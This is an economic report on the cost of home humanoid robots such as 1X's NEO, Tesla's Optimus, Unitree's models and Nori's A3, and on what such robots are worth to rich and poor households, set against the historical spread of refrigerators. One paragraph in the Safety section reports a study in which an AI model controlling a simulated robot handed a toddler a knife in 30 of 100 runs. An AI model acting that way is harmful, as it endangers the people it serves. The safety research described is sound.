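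The $499 monthly subscription will start later than the $20,000 sales and has a six-month minimum (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), so the shortest contract costs $2,994. After 40 months, a subscriber would have paid almost as much as a buyer without owning the robot. A year's subscription would cost 30% of the income of an American household in the poorest fifth, and twice what the typical family in a lower-middle-income country earns in a year.

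Remote human operators do some of NEO's housework. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise in *NEO Home Robot* that it will open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot remotely. Early customers have to accept this teleoperation, along with data recording in their homes. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid* reported that human operators did most of the chores when the Wall Street Journal tested NEO. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* reported that NEO can't cook yet and that only its hands are waterproof.

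### Optimus

Tesla started making Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in 2026. It calls these the first robots of production quality (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). The line is designed to make a million robots a year, but Elon Musk said in October that reaching that rate would take at least another year. Tesla has disclosed no output, orders or revenue for the robot (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

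Musk expects Tesla to start delivering Optimus robots to other companies around the end of 2027, first for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. Before then, Tesla has to improve the robot's AI and hands and make it durable enough not to wear out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Deliveries to families would presumably come later.

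Nobody can check what the target price includes because the robot is not on sale. At a gross margin of 35%, a $20,000 robot has to cost $13,000 to make, and a $30,000 robot $19,500. Counterpoint estimates that the current version costs more than $60,000 to make, so the unit cost would have to fall by at least two-thirds to reach either figure.

### Unitree's small humanoids

Unitree sells the R1 Air abroad for $4,900 before tax and shipping. The price includes a six-month warranty and a battery that lasts about an hour. Owners can't program the robot, and it has no working hands. Unitree tells users to keep a safe distance from it at all times, which would be difficult in a small kitchen. If shipping cost $500 and duties and taxes added 25%, the total would be (4,900 + 500) × 1.25 = $6,750. That is more than two years' income for the typical household in a lower-middle-income country.

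A newer two-armed R1 starts at 26,900 yuan and accepts hands with two, three or five fingers, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026). Prices for Unitree's larger G1 show how much such additions can cost. Unitree lists the basic G1 at $13,500 before tax and shipping. The other prices below are from Top3DShop's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot by Unitree Robotics*.

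| G1 version | Joints | Working hands | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, direct from Unitree | 23 | None | $13,500 |
| Basic, from the reseller | 23 | None | $21,500 |
| EDU Standard | 23 | None | $42,435 |
| EDU Plus | 29 | None | $52,367 |
| EDU Ultimate A | 43 | Three fingers | $64,292 |
| EDU Ultimate D | 41 | Five fingers, with touch sensors | $73,900 |

A pair of three-fingered hands adds about $11,900 to the EDU Plus, and the best five-fingered pair adds $21,500.

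EDU Standard costs almost $21,000 more than Basic. It adds an AI computer, stronger knees and arms, and permission to write software for the robot, but no extra joints. The hardware probably accounts for only a small part of the price difference. Unitree can charge laboratories more because they can't do their research on the locked Basic version.

Other records confirm these higher prices. MIT lists a December 2025 quote of $60,000 for a G1 with three-fingered hands. RobotShop's *Unitree G1 EDU Ultimate A (U3) Humanoid Robot (US)* lists a similar one at $65,900, including American tariffs. If three-fingered hands added as much to the price of the $13,500 robot as they do at the reseller, it would cost about $25,400. That is a fairer starting point for a household than either extreme, although the robot would still need software that can do housework.

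Some cheap humanoids are closer to toys. Noetix's Bumi costs 9,998 yuan (about $1,430) in China, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). It is 94 cm tall, weighs 12 kg, and is meant for education, hobbies and companionship. American Satellite's *Noetix BUMI Standard Humanoid Robot (Coming June 2026)* lists it for American buyers at $5,995, more than four times the Chinese price.

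### Nori's A3

The A3 has a wheeled base instead of legs, but the two arms on its column make it a candidate for a general-purpose robot. Its $1,688 price includes assembly, a warranty and support, according to *Nori A3* (Li, 2026). The price is about one month's income for the American household, seven months' for the typical family in a lower-middle-income country and 16 months' for the household at the extreme poverty line.

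Nori kept its budget to $1,688 by using cheap hobbyist geared motors and leaving out a powerful computer. A small onboard computer handles movement and safety, while the larger AI models run on a separate machine over a network. One reader of the company's launch announcement suggested adding an entry-level Nvidia robot computer, but said its price had risen from $250 to $499. At $499, it would add about 30% to the robot's cost.

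According to its founder, Nori aims the A3 at developers and researchers and sells optional software separately (AntonioLi, *Launch HN*). Owners have to train the robot themselves, according to *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026). The first units shipped on 21 July 2026, and Nori planned a second batch of 100 for the autumn.

Li's paper describes software that keeps the motors from burning out, but it gives no measurements of precision, repeatability or how much the arms sag under load. Another reader of the announcement expected jerky, imprecise movement from such motors. An arm that can lift 1.5 kg could pick toys off the floor but often couldn't lift a full cooking pot.

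The A3's price is plausible. Li compares the A3 with YOR, a research robot with $9,250 of parts, but also lists AhaRobot, another two-armed robot, at $1,000 to $2,000. The price could therefore cover Nori's parts, though perhaps not much of its engineers' pay.

### EngineAI's cost claim

EngineAI's chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, said in August 2026 that a humanoid able to do practical work in factories and homes cost less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,300). Comparable robots cost more than a million yuan three years earlier, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026).

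If Zhao meant unit cost, a 35% gross margin would give a price of about 154,000 yuan, or $22,000. A unit cost of about 100,000 yuan is believable for a small robot, since Unitree's average unit cost was about 61,000 yuan in 2025. It would be very low for an adult-sized robot, since UBTECH's full-size humanoids cost about 213,000 yuan each to make in early 2026.

A tenfold fall in production cost is harder to believe. Unitree's humanoids sold for about eight times their unit cost in 2023. If Zhao compared a 2023 selling price with a 2026 production cost, most of the difference could be profit.

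### Were earlier promises kept?

Musk made the Optimus promises in this table at Tesla events and on calls with investors.

| Date | Promise | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Optimus prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| September 2022 | Optimus probably below $20,000, with orders in three to five years | Deadline is September 2027; estimated unit cost is above $60,000 |
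| April 2024 | Sales outside Tesla possible by the end of 2025 | None; Musk now expects deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots made in 2025 | A few hundred or fewer, by Omdia's estimate |
| July 2025 | Unitree R1 from 39,900 yuan | On sale, with a cheaper version |
| October 2025 | First NEOs in customers' homes in 2026 | Still a pre-order in October |

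In October 2024 Musk also raised his price for an Optimus made in volume to between $20,000 and $30,000. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* still gives Tesla's target as under $20,000.

In April 2024, outside sales of Optimus were supposedly 20 months away. In October 2026, they were supposedly still 14 months away, so the expected wait had shortened by only six months in 30. At that pace, the remaining 14 months would take almost six years. Two dates are too few for a good forecast, but they are a good reason to treat the end of 2027 as the earliest likely date for outside sales.

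Unitree has a better record. Reuters reporters Li and Woo gave the R1's launch price as 39,900 yuan (about $5,600), and overseas buyers could get one for $5,900. Deliveries began in the second quarter of 2026, according to Robozaps' *Unitree R1*. The standard R1 still costs $5,900. The R1 Air is $1,000 cheaper because it has 20 joints instead of 26 and one camera instead of two, so its lower price doesn't show that the original robot became cheaper.

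The G1 started at $16,000, according to SVC Online's *Unitree Introducing*, and now costs $13,500. But the basic G1 and the R1 have no working hands, so Unitree could deliver them on time without solving the hand problem that is delaying Optimus.

Customers also depend on the maker staying in business. K-Scale Labs, an American company that tried to sell low-cost humanoids, has closed, and a member of its user community blamed cheap Chinese competitors. A three-year warranty from a young company may be worth much less than three years of repairs, because the company could close before the warranty ends.

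### Prices below cost and far above it

A company can sell robots at a loss if the state or investors cover the difference. China's humanoid makers receive state subsidies, eWeek notes. If a robot costs $30,000 to make and sells for $20,000, the maker loses $100 million on 10,000 robots, which a well-funded start-up might accept to prove that people want the product. On a million robots it would lose $10 billion. Poorer households would buy in the millions, so an introductory price is weak evidence of what they will pay later.

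Robots in homes also produce training data. Tesla has no fleet of robots to learn from, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 that will practise tasks in its Optimus Academy. At $60,000 each, they would cost between $600 million and $1.2 billion. A company that sells its robots at a loss to families who agree to be recorded gets similar data for less. Li similarly argues for cheap hardware because the cost of each robot limits how quickly researchers can collect demonstrations.

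Paying NEO's remote operators could make its subscription unprofitable even if the robot is cheap to build. One hour of remote help a day at an assumed $15 an hour comes to about $456 a month, which would leave $43 of the $499 monthly fee for the robot, repairs and everything else. The price makes sense only if NEO soon needs much less help, or if 1X values the recordings highly.

Prices are often far above cost when the buyers are a few laboratories and companies. These prices include support and custom work, and the few orders have to cover years of development. Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, though the contract may include software and services. The buyer has ties to Agility, so an independent customer might not accept the same price. Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue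 of $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It still raised about $465 million when it listed on the stock market in November.

### The case for volume

Makers argue that mass production will bring these prices down to what families can afford. Børnich told Koetsier that humanoids are "a manufacturing problem", though most people think they are a robotics problem. Koetsier compares humanoids with Tesla's batteries and SpaceX's rocket engines, which sceptics also expected to stay expensive.

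The strongest part of the case concerns fixed costs. Guo Tao, a researcher at the Chinese consultancy Internet Economy Institute, told China Daily that larger shipments spread development and factory costs over more robots. If a company spends $100 million a year on development, that is $10,000 per robot at 10,000 robots a year and $1,000 per robot at 100,000. 1X hopes to be making more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

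Savings on the robot itself depend on the learning rate. Suppose Tesla has made 1,000 of the current Optimus robots at a cost of $60,000 each and wants a 35% gross margin.

| Target price | Robots needed at a 20% learning rate | Robots needed at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 33,000 | 46 million |
| $20,000 | 115,000 | 2.2 billion |

At a rate of 20%, Tesla's Fremont line could make enough robots to bring the price down to either level within a few weeks of reaching full speed. At 7%, the rate in Unitree's accounts for 2024 and 2025, getting down to even $30,000 would take 46 years of production at full speed.

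High-volume production also requires a robot that people want to keep. 1X had a working factory before it had a robot ready for the public, and Tesla has installed most of a production line meant to make a million robots a year while its engineers are still redesigning the hands.

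## What would a home robot cost to run, and what is its work worth?

A $20,000 home robot would cost a family about $7,800 a year to own, and a $2,000 one about $2,100, even if both needed only a little human help. For the typical household in a lower-middle-income country, saving two hours of housework a day is worth about $510 a year. To be worth buying there, a robot would have to be very cheap and work almost entirely by itself.

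### The yearly bill

Suppose the robot works four hours a day, which is how long 1X's NEO runs on its 842 Wh battery, according to Mchunu. It lasts five years and then has no resale value. Repairs cost 7.5% of the purchase price a year, the middle of the 5 to 10% that Knuhtsen and colleagues give as typical for industrial service contracts. The family borrows the full price at 8% and repays it steadily, so its average debt is half the price. A remote operator paid $15 an hour controls the robot for 5% of its working time, or 73 hours a year, and software costs $20 a month.

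The two columns on the right use Knuhtsen and colleagues' deliberately harsh assumptions for a warehouse robot, which are that it lasts two years, needs a service contract costing 15% of its price each year, and always has a human operator.

| Yearly cost | $20,000 robot | $2,000 robot | $20,000 robot, harsh case | $2,000 robot, harsh case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, spread over its life | $4,000 | $400 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
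| Repairs | $1,500 | $150 | $3,000 | $300 |
| Replacement battery | $100 | $30 | – | – |
| Electricity | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Subscription | $240 | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| Remote operators | $1,100 | $1,100 | $21,900 | $21,900 |
| Interest | $800 | $80 | $800 | $80 |
| Total | $7,800 | $2,060 | $36,000 | $23,580 |

Electricity adds little to the cost of running a robot in a rich country. A full charge takes about 1 kWh from the wall, which costs around 17 cents. A battery rated for 1,000 charges lasts 2.7 years at one charge a day, so a robot used for five years needs one replacement battery, at an assumed cost of $500 for the large robot and $150 for the small one.

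Operators make up more than half the cost of the $2,000 robot. Making that robot for half the price would save the family $315 a year, while halving the operator help it needs would save $550. 1X's operators are in the United States, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. Hiring operators in a poorer country at $3 an hour would cut the bill for either robot by about $880.

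Knuhtsen and colleagues found that a Unitree G1 moving boxes could cost less than $30 an hour even under harsh assumptions, which is less than a human worker costs. But their robot works two shifts a day. The $20,000 home robot and its service contract cost $13,000 a year, which comes to $8.90 an hour if the robot works only four hours a day, or 1,460 hours a year. If it worked nine hours a day, it would cost about $4 an hour.

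The table leaves out accidents. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide* (Alvy, 2026) reports that a humanoid that lived with the historian Emily Kate Genatowski for a year broke her crockery, and that no insurer would cover it. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of accidents for a simulated delivery robot. The most successful of the seven navigation methods tested delivered 70% of its orders on time and intact but still lost $28.40 per run, including $14.38 for the expected cost of injuring pedestrians. The study adapted its injury costs from vehicle crashes, so they may be too high for a slow robot in a kitchen.

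### The price after shipping and tax

A buyer in a poorer country usually pays for shipping, then import duty, then sales tax on the total. If shipping a small robot in bulk costs $100, duty is 10% and sales tax is 18%, a $2,000 robot costs:

(2,000 + 100) × 1.10 × 1.18 = $2,726

A $20,000 robot would cost about $26,600 with $500 for shipping. Tax rates vary a lot between countries. The small robot would cost $2,310 with no duty and a 10% sales tax, and $3,150 with 25% duty and a 20% sales tax. These prices exclude a local dealer's profit.

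Credit is also more expensive in poor countries. At 25% interest, a rate small lenders there often charge, the $2,726 robot would cost about $1,180 a year, even with no subscription or remote help. That is 40% of the typical household's income in a lower-middle-income country.

### What robots can do at home

The best robot software still fails more than half the time on a broad set of simulated chores, though it is improving quickly. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly competition in which software controls a wheeled, two-armed robot in virtual homes. The 2026 edition has 100 activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), by one of the teams, a run counts as a full success only if the robot meets every goal within 1.5 times the average time human operators took to do the same task by remote control.

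The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) fully succeeded in 454 of 1,000 runs (45.4%) and completed 88 of the 100 activities at least once. In 2025 the winning team, Robot Learning Collective, managed 12.4%. Success rates probably rose several-fold in a year, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 result comes from a hidden test and the 2026 one from a public set of tasks. But the 2025 team scored about the same on its public and hidden tests, and the 2026 rules were stricter about time.

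Long chores are hard because small mistakes add up, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-placed entry. Activities in the 2025 challenge took 6.6 minutes on average (*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, 2025). If a chore has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it finishes the chore 44% of the time (0.96^20). To finish 99% of the time, it has to get each step right 99.95% of the time, unless it can notice and correct mistakes.

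A family would gain almost nothing from a robot with a 45% success rate. Suppose it attempts ten chores a day. If each success saves ten minutes and each failure takes eight minutes to put right, the family saves 45 minutes a day but spends 44 fixing failures.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports a 74.5% success rate on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, but 57.4% on a larger version, RoboCasa365. In real homes, objects also slip, bend and break. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (October 2026) notes that no robot can yet reliably do the laundry from start to finish, including sorting, hanging, folding and ironing. Even Weave Robotics' Isaac, which is built only for folding, is slow. It takes 90 seconds to fold a T-shirt, or an hour to fold 40, according to the BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots*.

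Hardware also limits how much work the robot can do. After 10 to 15 minutes of carrying 5 kg, the G1 needs 5 to 10 minutes to cool down, so Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it can work only 50 to 67% of the time. Most G1s doing paid work have human operators and carry light boxes, which is much easier than clearing a table.

There is no independent account yet of owning a NEO. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called it "upcoming" on 3 November 2026. The best evidence is the Wall Street Journal's launch test, in which NEO was slow and made mistakes even when people operated it. 1X has since given it more sensitive, water-resistant hands, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, considers reliable autonomy the missing part. According to Notebookcheck, 1X has not said which chores NEO will do without a person's help.

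Customers of robot cleaning services have more experience with humanoids at home. Tau Robotics began sending humanoids into San Francisco homes in late July 2026, at $30 an hour. The robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty bins and clear light clutter (PYMNTS, *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*). One customer thought the robot did a solid job (De La Cruz, *Present-Day Developments*, 2026), and by September the service had a waiting list (Euronews, *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, 2026).

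But a person controls Tau's robot remotely. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said today's AI can't fully control a humanoid, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. An adult also has to be home for the whole visit. Another San Francisco company, Gatsby, charged $150 for a clean that took about three hours, or about $50 an hour. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* describes the robot as working alone in the flat, but someone may have been controlling it remotely.

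No company has published how much of its robots' housework operators do. Operators seem to do nearly all of it at Tau, and 1X expected them to do most of it when NEO reached its first customers. The harsh case, which assumes full teleoperation, is therefore close to how home robots work today, while the 5% in the ordinary case is a forecast.

### Safety

The main international standard for robots that help people at home, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. It covers hazards such as collisions, crushing and loss of stability. Such rules are hard to apply to two-legged robots because an emergency stop usually cuts the power, and a humanoid without power falls over. If a 30 kg robot's centre of mass drops 80 cm, the fall releases about 235 joules, as much energy as a 5 kg bowling ball dropped from nearly 5 metres.

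Software can also make dangerous choices. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) let Anthropic's Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the researchers described a situation in words. But Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs when it controlled the robot. A maker therefore can't show that a robot is safe by testing its software's written answers. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real accident rates would be much lower.

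### What an hour of housework is worth

Poor families do a lot of housework. In India's 2024 Time Use Survey, women who did unpaid domestic work spent an average of 289 minutes a day on it, and men spent 88. A couple with those averages does 6.3 hours a day between them. American adults average about two hours a day each.

A family can value those hours at what it would cost to hire somebody else, or at what its own members' time is worth to them. A robot is worth no more than the lower of the two, unless the family prefers a machine for other reasons, such as privacy.

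Hired help is cheap in much of the world. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that domestic workers earn about 56% of what other employees earn. If the average employee in a lower-middle-income country earns $250 for a 200-hour month, a domestic worker at that ratio earns $0.70 an hour (0.56 × $250 ÷ 200). The 56% is a global average, so the wage in a given city could easily be half or double this figure.

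A family's own time is harder to value, because most of it has no price. Agness, Baseler and colleagues (2024), in *Valuing the Time of the Self-Employed*, studied 332 farming households in western Kenya in 2019. Participants stated the lowest wage they would accept for a few hours of weeding and digging. They also stated how much cash, and how many hours of work, they would give for a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning an irrigation pump. A random draw then set the actual price, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

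Participants asked for about the market wage, $0.77 an hour, to work for cash. But the cash they would pay for a ticket, divided by the hours they would work for it, came to only 40% of that. Agness and colleagues concluded that people treat cash differently from goods, asking for more when they are paid in cash and offering less when they buy. After correcting for this, the researchers valued participants' time at 60% of the market wage, or $0.46 an hour.

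The jobs in the study were heavy farm work. An hour of housework may be worth less, since it is often lighter and a parent can do it while watching children. Participants also struggled to find paid work, and only 27% thought they could find a full week of it. A robot that saved them time would often give them rest or more time on their own farm rather than cash to repay a loan.

Estimates from other studies vary widely. Agness and colleagues cite an estimate of about 90% of the market wage for family farm labour in India. In rural Ethiopia, *Revisiting money and labor for valuing environmental goods and services* (2020) found only 39%, or $0.54 to $0.70 for a whole day in 2007–08 prices. Wages are more consistent. In the villages of Kano, Nigeria, *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) put average daily pay at about $3, and the Kenyan workers made slightly more than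 that for a 4.2-hour day.

It is therefore reasonable to assume a wage of $0.50 an hour for the household at the extreme poverty line. At 60% of that wage, its time is worth $0.30 an hour. The middle household's time is worth at most $0.70 an hour, since it can hire help at that rate. If the American household's members can earn $15 an hour and the 60% figure from Kenya applies to them, their time is worth $9 an hour.

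### Break-even prices

Now suppose a much better robot than any on sale. It saves each household two hours a day, or 730 hours a year, without remote help or a subscription. At half a person's speed, that takes it four hours of work. Electricity and batteries cost $90 a year. The purchase price, repairs and interest together cost 20% + 7.5% + 4% = 31.5% of the price each year. The most the household should pay, including shipping and tax, is:

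(yearly value of the time saved − 90) ÷ 0.315

For the middle household, that is (511 − 90) ÷ 0.315, or about $1,340. The last column of the table excludes taxes and $100 for shipping. The taxes are an 8% sales tax for the American household and the duty and sales tax used above for the others.

| Reference household | Value of an hour | Value per year | Break-even price, all included | Break-even price before shipping and tax |
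|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth, rich country | $9.00 | $6,570 | $20,600 | $18,900 |
| Typical, lower-middle-income country | $0.70 | $511 | $1,340 | $930 |
| Extreme poverty line | $0.30 | $219 | $410 | $215 |

The American household's time is worth 13 times as much as the middle household's, but the American household could pay 20 times as much for the robot. This is because electricity, batteries and shipping cost about the same everywhere, so they take a larger share of the value of the robot's work where time is worth less.

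All three households borrow at 8% in this calculation, so lack of credit doesn't explain the gap. A rich family in India could easily afford a $20,000 robot, but its break-even price would be the same as the middle household's because it can hire somebody to do two hours of housework a day for $511 a year. At a more realistic 25% interest, the break-even price before shipping and tax falls to $710 for the middle household and $150 for the poorest.

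Remote help makes the gap much wider. After paying $1,340 a year for the subscription and operators in the first table, the American household could still pay $16,300 for a robot, but the middle household would lose money even if the robot were free. Cheaper operators wouldn't solve the problem. If someone in the same city would control the robot for $0.70 an hour, the household could pay that person the same wage to come and do the work, probably faster.

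For the poorest household, the result depends heavily on the value of time. At the Kenyan estimate of $0.46 an hour, the robot would be worth buying at $500 before shipping and tax, and at the full Kenyan wage it would be worth $1,060. At the Ethiopian values, the time saved in a year would be worth less than the robot's electricity and batteries.

The break-even price depends just as much on the number of hours the robot works. If it did all 6.3 hours of the Indian couple's daily housework, and lasted as long despite the extra use, the break-even price including tax would rise to about $4,200. That is close to a ceiling for ordinary housework at $0.70 an hour. Nori's A3 is already priced well below that, at $1,688, but nobody has shown that it can do even two hours of useful housework a day.

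### When the work is worth more

The strongest reason to buy an expensive robot is to help care for old or disabled people. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Brenda and Brian Marquis, a disabled couple in New Hampshire who couldn't find enough home care workers. A university laboratory lent them Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that reminds Brian, who has dementia, to eat and drink, and guides him through his exercises.

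A robot that replaced one hour a day of care, at an assumed $30 an hour, would save $10,950 a year and be worth about $34,500. A public programme that pays for this care could save enough to justify buying robots for families who couldn't afford them. In a lower-middle-income country, a robot that let a daughter take a job paying $150 a month instead of looking after her father would be worth about $5,400, four times its value for housework.

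Replacing a carer requires a robot that can safely stay alone with a frail person. The Stretch robot gives reminders, but it doesn't replace the carer who helps somebody out of bed. A humanoid could badly hurt a person with limited mobility if it fell. Tau requires an adult to be at home while its robots clean a flat.

A family could also use a robot to earn money. A robot that worked at a person's speed for ten hours a day, 300 days a year, on jobs that pay $0.70 an hour would earn $2,100 a year. Even if this use wore it out in three years, it would be worth about $4,300 to its owner. The G1 needs to cool down for up to half the time, which could lower that value to about $1,900. If many families in a town bought robots for the same work, competition would also lower the pay.

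A more capable robot would be worth more in every household. A robot that could repair machines or nurse the sick would replace work that pays several times a cleaner's wage. One that worked at full human speed could do twice as much housework in the same four hours.

Low estimates of the value of poor people's time may be wrong too. Agness and colleagues found that most economic studies of projects for self-employed workers value their time at zero, which makes labour-saving machines look worse than they are. VoxDev, in a summary of the research, recommends using at least 60% of the wage. Agness and colleagues also cite research linking more free time with better health, more education and more women in paid work, though a buyer may not count all of those benefits. Every extra ten cents of value per hour would raise the price worth paying for a robot by about $230, more than half of what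 the robot is worth to the poorest household.

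## How did refrigerators and washing machines reach poorer households?

Refrigerators took about 20 years to reach half of American homes and about 90 to reach half of the homes in rural China. An appliance could be worth its price to a poor family that still couldn't pay for it all at once, and the same can be true of a robot.

The first household refrigerators cost about $1,600 in the late 1910s, according to Emanuela Cardia's research, cited in *'Fridges and washing machines liberated women'* (2009). Econlife's *technology and the gender gap* (2014) reports that 48% of American families had an icebox in 1920 and only 1% had a mechanical refrigerator. The Henry Ford's *General Electric "Monitor-Top" Refrigerator, circa 1934* puts mechanical refrigerator ownership at 10% in 1930 and 56% in 1940.

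The table counts years from 1918. Dates marked "about" assume steady growth between surveys.

| Households | 10% had a refrigerator | 50% had one | Years after 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1930 | about 1939 | 12 and 21 |
| Britain | about 1955 | about 1967 | 37 and 49 |
| Urban China | about 1986 | about 1992 | 68 and 74 |
| Poorest quarter in Mexico | before 1996 | about 2002 | under 78, and 84 |
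| Rural China | about 1998 | about 2010 | 80 and 92 |
| India | before 2005 | after 2020 | under 87, and over 102 |

The British dates come from surveys reported in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women’s Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy* (Scott and Pavlisa, 2025). The Chinese dates come from the country's statistical yearbooks, which count refrigerators per 100 households and so slightly overstate the share of homes with one. India's National Family Health Survey found refrigerators in about 15% of homes in 2005–06 and 38% in 2019–21.

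Refrigerators took longer to reach the first 10% of homes than to spread from there to half. Ownership rose from 10% to 50% of homes in six to twelve years everywhere in the table except India and perhaps Mexico, where the date it reached 10% is unknown.

Washing machines spread differently from refrigerators. In the United States, 8% of families had one in 1920, about a dozen years after electric models went on sale, and 93% had one in 1959. A straight line between those figures reaches 50% in about 1940, some 30 years after launch. Urban China had 48 washing machines per 100 households in 1985, but only 7 refrigerators. In India, about 18% of homes had a washing machine in 2019–21, less than half the share that had a refrigerator.

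### Why ownership rises in an S-shape

The share of families that own a refrigerator barely rises with income among the poorest, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near the top. This is because a family has to pay for a whole refrigerator before it can own one. Suppose a refrigerator costs $300 and a family that can't borrow saves for it over ten months. It has to put aside $30 a month, which is 30% of a monthly income of $100 but 10% of a monthly income of $300. A family earning $100 needs almost all its money for food, so it spends a small raise on more food. For a slightly richer family, the same raise can be enough to start saving. Families differ in how much they want a refrigerator, so they buy at different incomes, and ownership climbs steeply instead of jumping at a single income.

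Surveys alone can't prove that higher incomes cause the purchases, because richer families also tend to live in places with better electricity and shops. Gertler, Shelef and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Demand for Energy-Using Assets among the World's Rising Middle Classes* (2016) by studying Oportunidades, a Mexican programme that paid poor mothers every two months if their children went to school and the family attended health checks. It raised incomes by about 20% on average and reached some five million families.

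*How Pro-Poor Growth Affects the Demand for Energy* (2013), an earlier version of the study, gives the details. The government chose 320 villages at random to start receiving money in April 1998, and 186 more to start in October 1999. The amounts also depended on each child's sex and school year, so families of the same size could receive very different sums. Surveyors followed about 10,000 households from 1997 to 2007.

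The median family's payments raised refrigerator ownership by 7 percentage points over six years, from a base of 4%. Gertler and colleagues estimate that the same money paid over four years would have raised it by nearly 13 points. Families in villages where payments started late bought more refrigerators than families that had received the same total in smaller payments since 1998. Starting late had about the same effect as an extra 6,000 pesos.

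That result makes sense if families can't borrow, because they spend a small regular payment on daily needs but can save part of a larger one. The payments also had more effect on families that started with more animals, and so were slightly less poor, which fits the lower part of an S-curve.

Chance decided when the payments began but not their total, which depended on a family's children. This is the study's weak point, because families with teenage girls may want refrigerators more than others do. The researchers therefore tested whether the payment formula predicted which families owned appliances in 1997, before the programme. It didn't predict who owned refrigerators or washing machines, but it did to some extent predict who owned stoves. The 13-point estimate is less certain than the 7-point one because it comes from a model of faster payments that no group received.

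Robot sales to poor families could therefore stay near zero through years of falling prices and then rise quickly, and a loan or instalment plan could matter as much as a price cut.

### Electricity counts for more than income

McNeil and Letschert (2010), in *Modeling diffusion of electrical appliances in the residential sector*, used data from 64 countries to predict how many refrigerators each country has per household. Their formula is:

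refrigerators per household = 1.4 ÷ (1 + e^(4.84 − 0.013I − 3.59E − 2.24U))

I is GDP per household in thousands of purchasing-power dollars, E is the share of homes with electricity, and U is the share of people who live in towns. The assumed ceiling of 1.4 is above 1 because some rich families own two. The formula accounts for 92% of the variation between countries.

The next table applies it to a low-income African country similar to Malawi and to a lower-middle-income country under three sets of conditions. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration.

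| Country | GDP per household | Homes with electricity | Urban population | Refrigerators per 100 homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income, like Malawi | $5,000 | 15% | 20% | 3 |
| Lower-middle-income | $25,000 | 50% | 33% | 17 |
| The same, with double the income | $50,000 | 50% | 33% | 23 |
| The same, with electricity everywhere | $25,000 | 100% | 33% | 64 |

By McNeil and Letschert's estimates, doubling income adds 6 refrigerators per 100 homes, while extending electricity from half of homes to all of them adds 47. They observe that fewer than 20% of homes usually have a refrigerator where household income is below $10,000, but by their own numbers, much of that gap is due to a lack of electricity. These estimates are inexact because rich countries are also more electrified and more urban, which makes the effects of income, electrification and urbanization hard to separate.

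The formula overestimated refrigerator ownership in India. Nearly all homes there have electricity and about a third of people live in towns, so the formula predicted more than 60 refrigerators per 100 homes by 2020, but the survey found 38. Many of those homes got electricity only recently, and a refrigerator is a poor buy where the power fails for hours a day. Rao and Ummel (2017) also note that energy forecasts mostly rely on average national income, which doesn't show how many families earn too little to start buying appliances.

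The model also leaves out the appliance's price. McNeil and Letschert expected falling prices to raise ownership and tried using the survey year as a stand-in for price, but it didn't improve the fit. They attribute this to a lack of data. Leaving out price is a serious gap when forecasting adoption of a product whose price may fall by half in a decade.

### What appliances cost in months of income

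In Britain in early 1951, an average refrigerator cost £72.50 and an average washing machine £44.20, while a male manual worker earned £8.01 a week. The refrigerator therefore cost about nine weeks' wages. Two years later, 8% of the people in a national survey had a refrigerator.

The American figures are rougher. The $1,600 price that Cardia reports had fallen to $170 about 26 years later. If it fell at a steady rate, 8.3% a year, it was about $570 in 1930 and $260 in 1939. Assuming a family income of $1,500 a year, those prices were 4.5 and 2.1 months' income. These estimates are probably too high, since prices of new products tend to fall fastest at the start.

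Gertler and colleagues found that the cheapest refrigerator in Mexico in 2003 cost almost twice the largest two-month payment. If that payment was 40% of a family's income over the two months, or twice the average, the refrigerator cost about 1.6 months' income.

| Appliance | Price in months of income | Ownership at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator, United States, 1930 | 4.5 | 10% |
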